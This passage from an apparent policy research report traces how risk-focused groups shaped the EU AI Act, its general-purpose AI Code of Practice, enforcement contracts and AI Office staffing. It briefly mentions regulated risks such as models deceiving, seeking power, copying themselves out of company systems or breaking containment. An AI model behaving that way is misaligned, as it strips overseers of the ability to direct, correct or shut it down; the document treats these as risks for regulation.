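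France had such a company in Mistral, founded in the spring of 2023, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Mistral put Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Emmanuel Macron, in charge of its EU relations. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, O started the June 2023 letter in which about 150 European companies attacked Parliament's text, together with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg.

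In August the German government invited Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, to its cabinet retreat, where he met all the ministers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In October, French, German and Italian officials discussed AI with technology companies. Afterwards Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for rules that favoured innovation, including for general-purpose AI.

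In November the three governments circulated a joint paper. They wanted the Act to regulate the uses of AI, and proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. France, which had written the first Council draft that covered general-purpose AI, was now leading the opposition. In the 18 months since that draft, Mistral had been founded and the release of ChatGPT had made AI a matter of national competition.

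Mistral and Aleph Alpha were not the only influence. American developers had been making the same arguments for longer, and their chief executives had been meeting European leaders all year. Politicians who wanted a domestic AI industry also had reason to accept these arguments without much lobbying. But a former minister with access to the president, a company that would have had to comply with the rules, and a sudden change in the government's position are stronger evidence of influence than anything the risk-focused groups can show in the Council.

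The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, but they could not have blocked the law on their own because a blocking minority needs at least four countries. Other governments might have joined them, though, so the Spanish presidency could hardly have ignored them.

Risk-focused researchers responded with open letters, newspaper articles and private appeals, and Tegmark campaigned publicly to keep foundation models in the Act. Parliament's negotiators were their allies and refused to accept purely voluntary rules. The researchers' contacts with governments are poorly documented. Tegmark had appeared on a panel with the Estonian government's chief information officer in 2022, a much weaker connection than a former minister who could speak to Macron.

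### The compromise

The Spanish presidency sent the governments a compromise on 28 November, describing the duties as "very limited" (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). All developers would evaluate and document their models and help the companies using them to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk would also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Following a code of practice would be one way to comply.

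A two-level system had a clear precedent in the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on the largest online platforms. But The Future Society had also argued for one. In September 2023 it published a detailed blueprint in which duties would increase with a model's capabilities, and in October the Spanish presidency began to consult governments about a similar tiered approach. In October and November, The Future Society also had three recorded meetings with people at the Commission who were close to the negotiation. One would expect this sequence of events if the group had influence.

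This is still not proof of influence, because Commission and Council officials needed to protect European start-ups while regulating OpenAI and Google, which a higher tier does almost by definition. Werner Stengg, the official The Future Society met most often, also talked to companies, including Meta. The Future of Life Institute had asked for something different that July. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) warned against putting foundation models and other general-purpose systems in separate classes, because companies might change how they sold their models to avoid the heavier duties. They did not propose a computing threshold.

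Negotiators reached a deal in December after talks that lasted about 36 hours.

| The institute's request, July 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Put the duties in the law instead of leaving them to the Commission | Met |
| Cover all general-purpose AI, not only foundation models | Mostly met, through a broad definition of a general-purpose model |
| Stop developers from escaping by excluding high-risk uses in their terms | Met for the duties on models |
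| Outside assessment before sale | Not met |
| Checks on who is using a model and for what | Not met |
| A new EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |

The Act regulates general-purpose AI, as the institute wanted, but less strictly than it had argued for. Some of the institute's defeats were surprising. For example, the Act doesn't require developers to carry out customer checks, even though the institute pointed out that Microsoft had already proposed a form of them and that OpenAI also supported them.

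Corporate Europe Observatory judged that the French, German and Italian resistance had been largely successful. That is fair in that the duties are light, and the codes of practice look like a concession to the three governments. The final text also spared smaller developers more than the November draft did, by limiting compulsory model evaluation to models with systemic risk and exempting free open-source models below that level from most of the documentation duties. The exemption suited Mistral, which had released models openly. But the Act still imposes binding duties with penalties, which the three governments had wanted to avoid.

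### What 10^25 means

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand of the Nvidia chips that leading developers used in 2023 would have needed about a month to perform that many.

For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

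training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

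6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 280 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens would just pass it.

The number of operations used in training is a convenient proxy for danger because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure in advance what a model will be able to do. But it tracks danger only loosely, since better methods can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, and a model can become more capable after its main training. The Act therefore lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it as posing one. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the term "systemic risk" mostly reflects how little regulators know about these models, and that the Act turns this uncertainty into a legal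 category without resolving it.

The November draft set the threshold at 10^26. President Joe Biden had used the same figure a month earlier in an executive order requiring American developers to report on their largest models, so the drafters probably took it from there. The draft's second test was whether a model had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In the final Act, the number of users is only one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model.

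Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations made a large practical difference because outside researchers estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 to train. On computing alone, the draft would have exempted GPT-4, while the final law would cover it. Mistral's published models were far below both thresholds. The change suited anyone who wanted to regulate OpenAI immediately but not Mistral, which included risk-focused groups but also Parliament and probably the French government. No public record shows who proposed it during the last ten days.

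The Act's most distinctive language is in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start. It mentions help with chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems controlling models that don't do what people intend. Risk-focused researchers had worried about these dangers for years when few others did. But the recital attributes the list to "international approaches", and much of the wording matches a code of conduct the G7 had published on 30 October 2023. If the researchers influenced this passage, they probably did so through the G7 or by changing what experts considered a serious risk, not by lobbying the Act's negotiators.

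### The ban on manipulation

The institute's campaign against manipulative AI is a second, smaller test. The ban in the Commission's proposal covered only "subliminal" techniques, which people don't consciously notice. In March 2022 the institute suggested deleting "subliminal" and banning systems that significantly distort behaviour or cause significant harm, including harm to society. Read literally, this would have banned any AI system likely to cause significant harm, manipulative or not, so negotiators could hardly have copied it.

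The institute also objected to a phrase in Voss's draft that would have limited the ban to systems built "with the objective to" manipulate. It argued that companies almost never intend the harm. It cited 2018 internal research at Facebook, which found that automated recommendations led to 64% of the decisions to join extremist groups on the site, though nobody had designed them for that.

By November 2022 the other rapporteur, Dragoş Tudorache, was pushing for a more comprehensive ban. Brakel told Politico that the institute would be much happier with Tudorache's amendment than with the existing text. The ban in the final Act covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones, and applies if they have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. This meets half of the institute's objection, because an effect is enough. But the techniques must still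 be purposeful or subliminal, so the recommendations in the Facebook example would probably remain legal.

The institute can claim a little more credit here than in the French case, because a rapporteur, Tudorache, took up its cause while it was lobbying. But he has not publicly said where he got the idea, and BEUC, which also wanted a wider ban, had far more recorded meetings with Members. The ban on harm to society, which was the part most distinctive to the institute, failed.

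### How much credit do risk-focused groups deserve?

The Act would very probably have contained some rules on general-purpose AI even without people focused on existential and long-term risk. Governments had noticed the gap by the autumn of 2021, and smaller firms had a strong commercial reason to want it closed. After ChatGPT, an AI law that did not cover chatbots would have looked absurd. It is less certain that the rules would have taken the same form. Without people who already understood the subject, Parliament might have settled for labels on AI-generated text or left the Commission to set the duties, as the Council had.

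The groups' most likely contribution was to prepare politicians for a problem that suddenly became urgent. When ChatGPT appeared, Members and their assistants already had definitions, draft articles and arguments from the institute and others. It is more likely than not that this made Parliament's text somewhat stronger or quicker to write, and Zenner's assessment and the Members' letter of April 2023 both support that. It is about as likely that The Future Society helped to shape the two-level system, but much less likely that its contribution was decisive.

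The evidence that risk-focused groups changed the Council's drafts is weak. Their role in saving the binding duties in December 2023 is also unclear, because Parliament's negotiators had their own political reasons to defend what they had voted for. Nobody has shown that any of the groups chose the figure of 10^25.

Further evidence could change this assessment. The French presidency's correspondence from the first months of 2022 would show whether its officials read the institute's amendments before writing their own. The drafts exchanged between 28 November and the final night in December would show who lowered the threshold, and perhaps why. Tudorache, Benifei or one of the Commission officials who proposed wording could also explain where particular sentences came from. Zenner has come closest to doing so, but he was speaking a year before the deal.

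## Who shaped the Code of Practice and its enforcement?

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or how safe the models must be. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Act is a product safety law, and such laws rely heavily on technical standards for these details. No standards existed for general-purpose models, and none were likely before August 2027, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Act therefore required the AI Office to organise a code of practice in the meantime.

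Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. One that refuses has the same legal duties and must convince the AI Office in some other way. Signing doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that comes with an official European standard, as the AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains. Signatories get more predictable enforcement. The European Commission says it will mainly check whether they keep to the code, and it promised to treat gaps in the first year as good-faith mistakes. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

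The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, which risk-focused groups care about most, applies to only five to 15 companies worldwide.

### A thousand participants and thirteen drafters

Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. More than 1,400 eventually took part and sent over 1,600 written comments. The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts, who ran four working groups and wrote the text. They produced drafts in November, December and March and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

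Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission said in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that this was because the code was mainly for them. The Commission had promised to be open about these discussions, for example by giving the minutes to all participants, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that this never happened.

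*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group, is the fullest account of the process, though it often relies on anonymous insiders. It found that 15 American companies made up nearly half the providers invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings, where they could not speak or type comments without a speaking slot. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, officials were telling them that only minor changes were possible.

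The deadlines for comments were also hard on small organisations. The drafters (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues) allowed two weeks for the first draft, nearly four weeks over Christmas for the second, and less than three weeks for the third.

Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but a thousand people reacting with emojis were little threat to the influence of a company with a large policy team and regular meetings with the chairs. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain more fairly called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society at all.

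The campaigners took their second complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, Euronews reported. It concerned Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, three outside firms the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product, Intellera belonged to a group that worked with several model providers, and the Centre took membership fees from Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties were legal and not automatically a conflict of interest, but might still be a political problem. According to insiders, the firms summarised comments for the drafters. This could have affected which arguments the drafters noticed, but nobody has pointed to a rule that changed as a result.

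### Who wrote the rules on systemic risk?

Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk, and nine people led those three. The second group covered how companies identify and assess systemic risk, the third technical safeguards, and the fourth how companies manage risk internally.

| Drafter | Role | Affiliation when appointed | Documented tie to a risk-focused group |
|---|---|---|---|
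| Matthias Samwald | Chair, group 2 | Medical University of Vienna | None established |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, group 2 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None established |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, group 2 | Independent designer, formerly at the UK AI Safety Institute | None established |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, group 3 | University of Montreal and Mila | Signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter; the institute later helped fund his non-profit |
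| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, group 3 | KIRA Center, Berlin | Ran the centre, which works on AI risks |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, group 3 | University of Cambridge | None established |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, group 4 | Stanford University; former Member of the European Parliament | None established |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, group 4 | GovAI | Directed its policy research |
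| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, group 4 | Stanford University | None established |

So at least three of the nine had such ties. Bengio's funding tie dates from June 2025, when he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. The third draft had come out three months earlier, and he had been warning about extinction since 2023, so the money can't explain his views.

As a drafter, Anderljung had far more than access, because he could put sentences into the text himself, but he sat on the group as an individual expert and did not represent GovAI. Whether GovAI had influence through him depends on who would have taken his place. As with the later scientific panel, the AI Office wanted people who understood how to test models for dangerous abilities, and others from that small field would probably have written much the same chapter. Civil rights lawyers or company engineers would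 have written a different one. The office's choice of expertise was therefore the most important decision. Risk-focused groups and their donors had prepared for that choice, perhaps without knowing it, by paying people for years to study a subject hardly anyone else studied.

The drafters also had less freedom than their position suggests, because everyone in the process knew that a code no large developer signed would be worthless. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the officials wanted to give the companies enough to get them to sign, but not everything.

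### Which risks made the list?

The drafters had to decide which systemic risks every signatory must examine. The list shrank from six to four.

| Version | Systemic risks on the main list |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| December 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
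| March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| July 2025 | The same four, with a duty to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights |

The code covered loss of control from its first draft, though the December draft used a milder name for it. The final code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. Six years earlier, Thomas Metzinger had failed to get even a section on long-term risks into a set of voluntary guidelines. The code's drafters had a better starting point because the AI Act's explanatory text already covered loss of control. Researchers worried about existential risk had developed much of the code's vocabulary, and several of the drafters used it in their own work.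 Those researchers' ideas are more closely linked to the code than to any part of the AI Act.

The dispute was over how the Code should treat discrimination. The December draft had split the risks into a main list and a much weaker list of "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then sent governments lobby papers asking, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move to the weaker list, and in March it was moved. Civil society groups and people who had negotiated the Act protested to Virkkunen. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the negotiators insisted that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks, and that making it voluntary to assess them "was never the intention".

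They had a good case, because the explanatory text that mentions loss of control also mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The companies had a legal argument too. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and even simple software can discriminate. The drafters may have found this argument convincing, and they had created the weaker list before the two companies asked to use it. Still, the companies made a specific request and the next draft included exactly that change, which is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most lobbying.

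In a concession to the rights groups, the final version requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists, but lets them decide whether they have found any. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside those four, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This suggests that officials still have these rights in mind.

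Keeping loss of control on the list did not require removing discrimination, and there is no sign that risk-focused groups asked for its removal. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute criticised the Commission for "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech" in trying to be friendly to innovation. But the March list looked as if the drafters had chosen the fears of risk-focused groups over those of rights groups, and rights groups had good reason to resent it.

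### Outside testing and incident reports

In 2022 and 2023 the Future of Life Institute tried and failed to get the Act to require an outside assessment before a company sold a general-purpose model. Much of this requirement returned in the code. The first draft called for independent testing where appropriate. The third required companies, with some exceptions, to get an independent assessment before releasing a model with systemic risk. The final code keeps that requirement unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or the company has searched seriously for qualified evaluators and found none.

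A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had pushed back against external evaluation. The code still requires it, but the first exception gives companies leeway because they make the initial judgement that two models are alike. Risk-focused groups therefore did better on this point in the code than in the law, although business usually gains ground at this technical stage. The reason may be that independent experts wrote the text. The rule also creates demand for organisations that test models, several of which depend on the same donors as the risk-focused groups.

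On incidents, the Act only requires companies to report serious ones "without undue delay". The first draft left the timing largely open, while the final code sets deadlines for an initial report:

- two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems;
- ten days for a death;
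- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Supporters of strict reporting won firm deadlines, but it would be hard for any group to take much credit. The Act already set limits of two, ten and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, and the drafters only had to copy them. The rule on breaches is distinctive, and seems to be the work of people who had thought about AI escaping human control, but it isn't known who proposed it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of event the rule was written for, but it happened in the code's lenient first year, a few weeks before the Commission could fine anyone for reporting late.

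### Who signed?

The companies' main complaint was that the code went beyond the AI Act. Google and Microsoft told governments this, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Euronews reported that the US government's mission to the EU also objected in a letter to the Commission. The Commission answers that the code creates no new obligations. This is formally true, but a company that doesn't sign has to design its own way of complying and hope that the AI Office accepts it.

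Supporters of a strong code said it would be good for business. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argued that a recognised standard of care would make AI risks insurable, and that a lack of trust was one of the main barriers to AI use in Europe.

Most leading Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Aleph Alpha, which had fought binding rules alongside Mistral in 2023, also signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

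xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophes and refused the one on copyright, which fits what insiders said about the drafting. The non-profit representative who described the resistance to external evaluation added that it was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Leading developers already tested for dangerous abilities and had published policies on them, so they could meet much of the safety chapter by continuing what they were doing. The copyright chapter threatened the way they collected their training data. Risk-focused groups may have succeeded partly because their proposals were less burdensome for the companies than the copyright rules.

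This also makes it hard to tell whether the code has changed what companies do. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* observes that Anthropic did what the code suggests when it gave Claude Mythos only to selected partners. But Anthropic said it was trying to prevent misuse and give defenders time to prepare, reasons it would have had without the code.

### The first months of enforcement

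The AI Office's powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

A few days earlier, researchers and civil society groups had written to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI was one of the organisations behind the letter. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and suggested cyber risks as one place to start. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

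The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives it as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Recipients of the safety and security questions included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Since so few companies have models with systemic risk, the copyright requests almost certainly reached more firms than the safety ones.

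A request like this is a preliminary step. If the answers are inadequate, the office can run its own evaluation of the model. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

SaferAI got the early action it had asked for. But the AI Office had spent a year in informal talks with providers before its powers began, so writing to them three weeks afterwards was the obvious next step. Authors and publishers could claim as much credit as SaferAI for the second set of requests. Members of the scientific panel contributed to the October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models breaking out of containment. Those questions are closer to what SaferAI wanted, but the summer's incidents had already given officials enough reason to ask them.

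### The outside evaluators

The AI Office has fewer than 40 people working on AI safety, so it buys outside expertise. In spring 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* divides the work into six lots. In each of the five lots on particular risks, contractors hold workshops with the office, describe how the harm might occur and propose thresholds for concern. They also build tests that only the Commission can see, brief officials on new developments and carry out complicated evaluations when asked. The sixth lot pays for software for testing AI agents.

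*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging AI safety organisations to bid, lists the budgets for the individual lots. The contractors' names in the table come from their own announcements and from press reports, so the list may be incomplete.

| Lot | Budget in the tender | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
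| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Not established |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, Epoch AI |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI |
| Risks to society, such as discrimination | €2.28 million together with the sixth lot | Technopolis |
| Software for testing agents | Included above | Not established |

METR confirms the contract that Politico reported. It gives the AI Office technical assistance on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and says the contract provides "a small part" of its income, without giving the amount. The sum is probably well below €1.8 million, because Epoch AI also has a contract for work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). The article dates the awards to late 2025, months before the summer's incidents, so those incidents can't have been the reason for hiring METR. Summaries of Politico's report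 in 24 Chasa and Digi24 said that the outside researchers would carry out oversight. METR describes a narrower role, and the Commission still decides whether to investigate or fine a company.

Even so, contractors who propose the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous are unusually well placed to influence enforcement. The contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks went largely to organisations the Commission already knew. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists SaferAI as a member and GovAI as a subcontractor. SaferAI was working for the AI Office when it helped to organise the letter telling the Commission to use its powers. GovAI, which employed one of the code's drafters, earns money from helping to apply the rules he worked on, and he now sits on the scientific panel. SecureBio (2026) had already won a similar contract from the US government,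 which suggests that such groups get hired because few others can do the work. Still, if Wavestone's business with Microsoft deserved a complaint, these overlapping roles should at least be fully disclosed.

METR has different potential conflicts of interest. It accepts no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. OpenAI also called it in to investigate the Hugging Face attack while METR was advising the regulator. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both have roots in effective altruism.

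Private donors also pay for some of the regulator's tools. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave $500,000 for tests of manipulation that FAR.AI is developing for the AI Office's contractors. The charity argued that the office had a mandate to enforce the rules but lacked the capacity. The grant is large compared with the €1.2 million that the Commission had set aside for the whole procurement lot, and it lets a donor decide which of the EU's tests get finished first.

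## Does working inside the institutions achieve more than lobbying them?

Officials decide what to do with a group's advice, however good it is, so some effective altruists have concluded that it is better to become an official. Several current and former Commission staff made this case in February 2026 in *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, when the EU was about to open its first general recruitment competition since 2019.

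### The insiders' case

They say that even fairly junior officials often decide the technical parts of a law and how to spend money. In some posts, one person has almost sole control over whole chapters of a draft, or over tens or hundreds of millions of euros a year. An official might decide questions on which few politicians have strong views, such as whether pandemic funding goes to measures that reduce catastrophic risk, which tests AI companies have to run, or which species a ban on cages covers first.

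They also say that most Commission jobs have little effect. An official's influence depends much more on their unit, the small team responsible for one subject, than on their rank. The influential units are hard to identify from outside, and the first unit someone joins tends to determine their later jobs. But the influential units are often no harder to get into than others, because most candidates are looking for something other than influence in a job.

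The Commission has about 32,000 staff. One source gives a guess of about two dozen people across the EU institutions who are effective altruists or close to the movement, with only one or two in most of the policy areas it discusses. It reports no one known to be working on global health for effective altruist reasons.

All this is testimony from insiders who have seen how officials write drafts, which outsiders rarely do, but they name no decision that anyone could check. They were also trying to recruit people. The most specific example comes from a reader in Brussels, who had heard of people with less than four years in the Commission deciding how to distribute millions of euros in development aid. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that they distributed the money differently than a colleague would have. A former official could make the case much stronger by publishing the successive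 drafts of one chapter and explaining who changed what.

### Five ways in

| Route | Who chooses | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Traineeship | Commission | Five months |
| Temporary contract | The unit with the vacancy | In the AI Office, one year at first and six at most |
| Open competition | Examiners, then a unit | Usually until retirement |
| Parliamentary assistant | A Member of Parliament | At most as long as the Member stays |
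| National secondment | A national government and the Commission | A few years |

Young people usually get in through a traineeship. One insider guessed, with low confidence, that more than 70% of Commission staff under 30 had started as trainees, but that only 10% to 20% of trainees get to stay. Trainees with some work experience, or a background in law, economics or a technical subject, have a better chance.

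Around a third of Commission staff are on temporary contracts. The insiders say that units often don't advertise these jobs publicly, so candidates need contacts. The European Commission (2026) says in a vacancy notice that it recruits from an open database of spontaneous applications to give everyone equal access. Both can be true, since anyone can enter the database but a candidate with contacts knows when a unit is about to search it. The AI Office is more open than most. In the summer of 2026, the European Commission (2026) publicly invited applications for contract posts there, where recruits can work on AI straight away. Contract staff may later get a permanent post through an internal competition. The 2026 competition offered 100 places, according to the training company EU Training (2026).

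Parliamentary assistants don't have to pass an exam, and they often write amendments. The insiders think political jobs like these offer the best chance of influence in Parliament. Officials on secondment stay on their government's payroll while they work in Brussels, so this route suits people who already have a government job.

### What are the odds of a permanent job?

The open competition produces a reserve list from which the institutions can hire. EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, sets the list at 1,490 people in its *Notice of open competition* (2026) and warns that a place on it doesn't guarantee a job. An update under the insiders' post estimated that about one in three people on the list would be hired. It put the number of applicants in 2019 at about 25,000 and assumed the same number for 2026, though it said there would probably be many more.

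There were. EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026) gives a final total of 174,727 applicants, so the average applicant's chance is:

chance of a job = places on the list ÷ applicants × share of the list hired = 1,490 ÷ 174,727 × 1/3 ≈ 0.28%

The chance of being hired is about one in 350. Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026), in *The EU offers about €6,000 a month and a lifelong job*, expected the institutions to hire about 750 people, or half the list, which would raise the chance to about one in 230.

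| Number of applicants | Chance of reaching the list | Chance of a job if a third are hired | Chance of a job if half are hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (used in the update) | 6.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 55,000 (EPSO's forecast) | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 174,727 (actual) | 0.85% | 0.28% | 0.43% |

The 2019 competition had 22,644 candidates for 147 places on its list, a 0.65% chance, but most people who made the list seem to have been hired. A permanent job is therefore probably harder to get this time, even though the list is ten times as long.

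These are averages, and a well-prepared candidate should do better. Many applicants may also not turn up. *EPSO exam* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) reports that 30% of the people invited to a trial of the testing system in January were absent. If the same share missed the competition, those who took the tests would have about a 0.4% chance of a job. Nationality also affects a candidate's chances, because almost half the applicants are Italian and the Commission's hiring rules favour underrepresented countries (Euronews, *EPSO*, 2026).

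Testing began only on 9 November 2026, so this competition can't have put anyone into the Commission yet. The winners also need a unit to select them, so they can't simply choose an influential one.

### Training people for the jobs

Several programmes try to improve these odds. The EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which began in 2022 and later became Talos, focused on AI and cybersecurity and offered training, three-month placements and help with job applications, according to *Career Resources*, a list of advice on European AI policy careers. Impactful Policy Careers runs similar fellowships for people interested in farm animals or global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers has organised a group to prepare for the competition. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, lists the AI Office on its job board among employers that could help advanced AI go well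 (80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office*).

A fellowship can easily count how many of its fellows find policy jobs, but it can learn little about its effect on policy from that number. Suppose ten of 20 fellows get jobs in Brussels and seven would have got one anyway, so the programme has added three people. If only one of the three works in a unit with real discretion, any effect on policy depends on whether that person decides differently from whoever would otherwise have had the job. To show an effect, the fellowship would have to follow its fellows for years and find out what they decided, which their employers would mostly want to keep confidential.

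Risk-focused groups also have much bigger competitors in getting people into EU jobs. Sweden's government has offered its citizens free training for almost seven years, and the Netherlands provides free courses and materials, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Bătălia pentru viitorii birocrați ai UE* (2026). They do this partly because today's entry-level officials could be running departments in 10 to 20 years.

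### Who works in the AI Office's safety unit?

About seven weeks after the insiders published their post, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) suggested in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that effective altruists were already well established in the part of the Commission that matters most to them. He wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, and described a growing focus on catastrophes that competes with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. MLex, a regulatory news service, published the article as comment. Most of it is behind a paywall, and the public opening doesn't give the number of officials, name any of them or explain what counts as a link.

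Virkkunen told Parliament that the unit had more than 40 of the AI Office's about 140 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If "many" meant ten people, they would be about a quarter of the unit and over 40% of the insiders' estimate of two dozen across all institutions and causes.

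The two accounts could both be right. The insiders said that *most* areas had one or two effective altruists, so AI could be an exception. The two accounts may also include different people. A participant at one of the movement's conferences called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement" in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). An official who once worked for an organisation with effective altruist donors has a link to the movement, but may not share its outlook or appear in the insiders' count. The insiders also had a reason to give a low estimate, because they were arguing that people like them were scarce, while the article was only worth writing if there were quite a few.

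Other reporting doesn't settle the question. The unit had 37 officials shortly before it gained its enforcement powers, according to a Politico profile summarised in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The summary doesn't mention effective altruism, and the Commission withholds most of the officials' names because they are not senior. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names a few early recruits. Jan Brauner came from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Those jobs suggest relevant expertise but don't establish a link to effective altruism.

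The choice of the unit's head is some evidence that risk-focused groups don't control it. When the post was still vacant after 100 days, the Centre for Future Generations published *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. The unit went about a year and a half without a permanent head before the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in January 2026. He is a career official who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges, and he has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. His staff may still have a lot of influence because they know more about the subject than he does.

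The unit would have to work on catastrophic risks regardless of who its officials were, because the AI Act and the Code of Practice cover loss of control over AI and the risk that AI helps people develop weapons. Evidence that the officials' outlook matters would have to come from choices the law leaves open, such as how many people work on loss of control and how many on discrimination.

### Would someone else have done the same?

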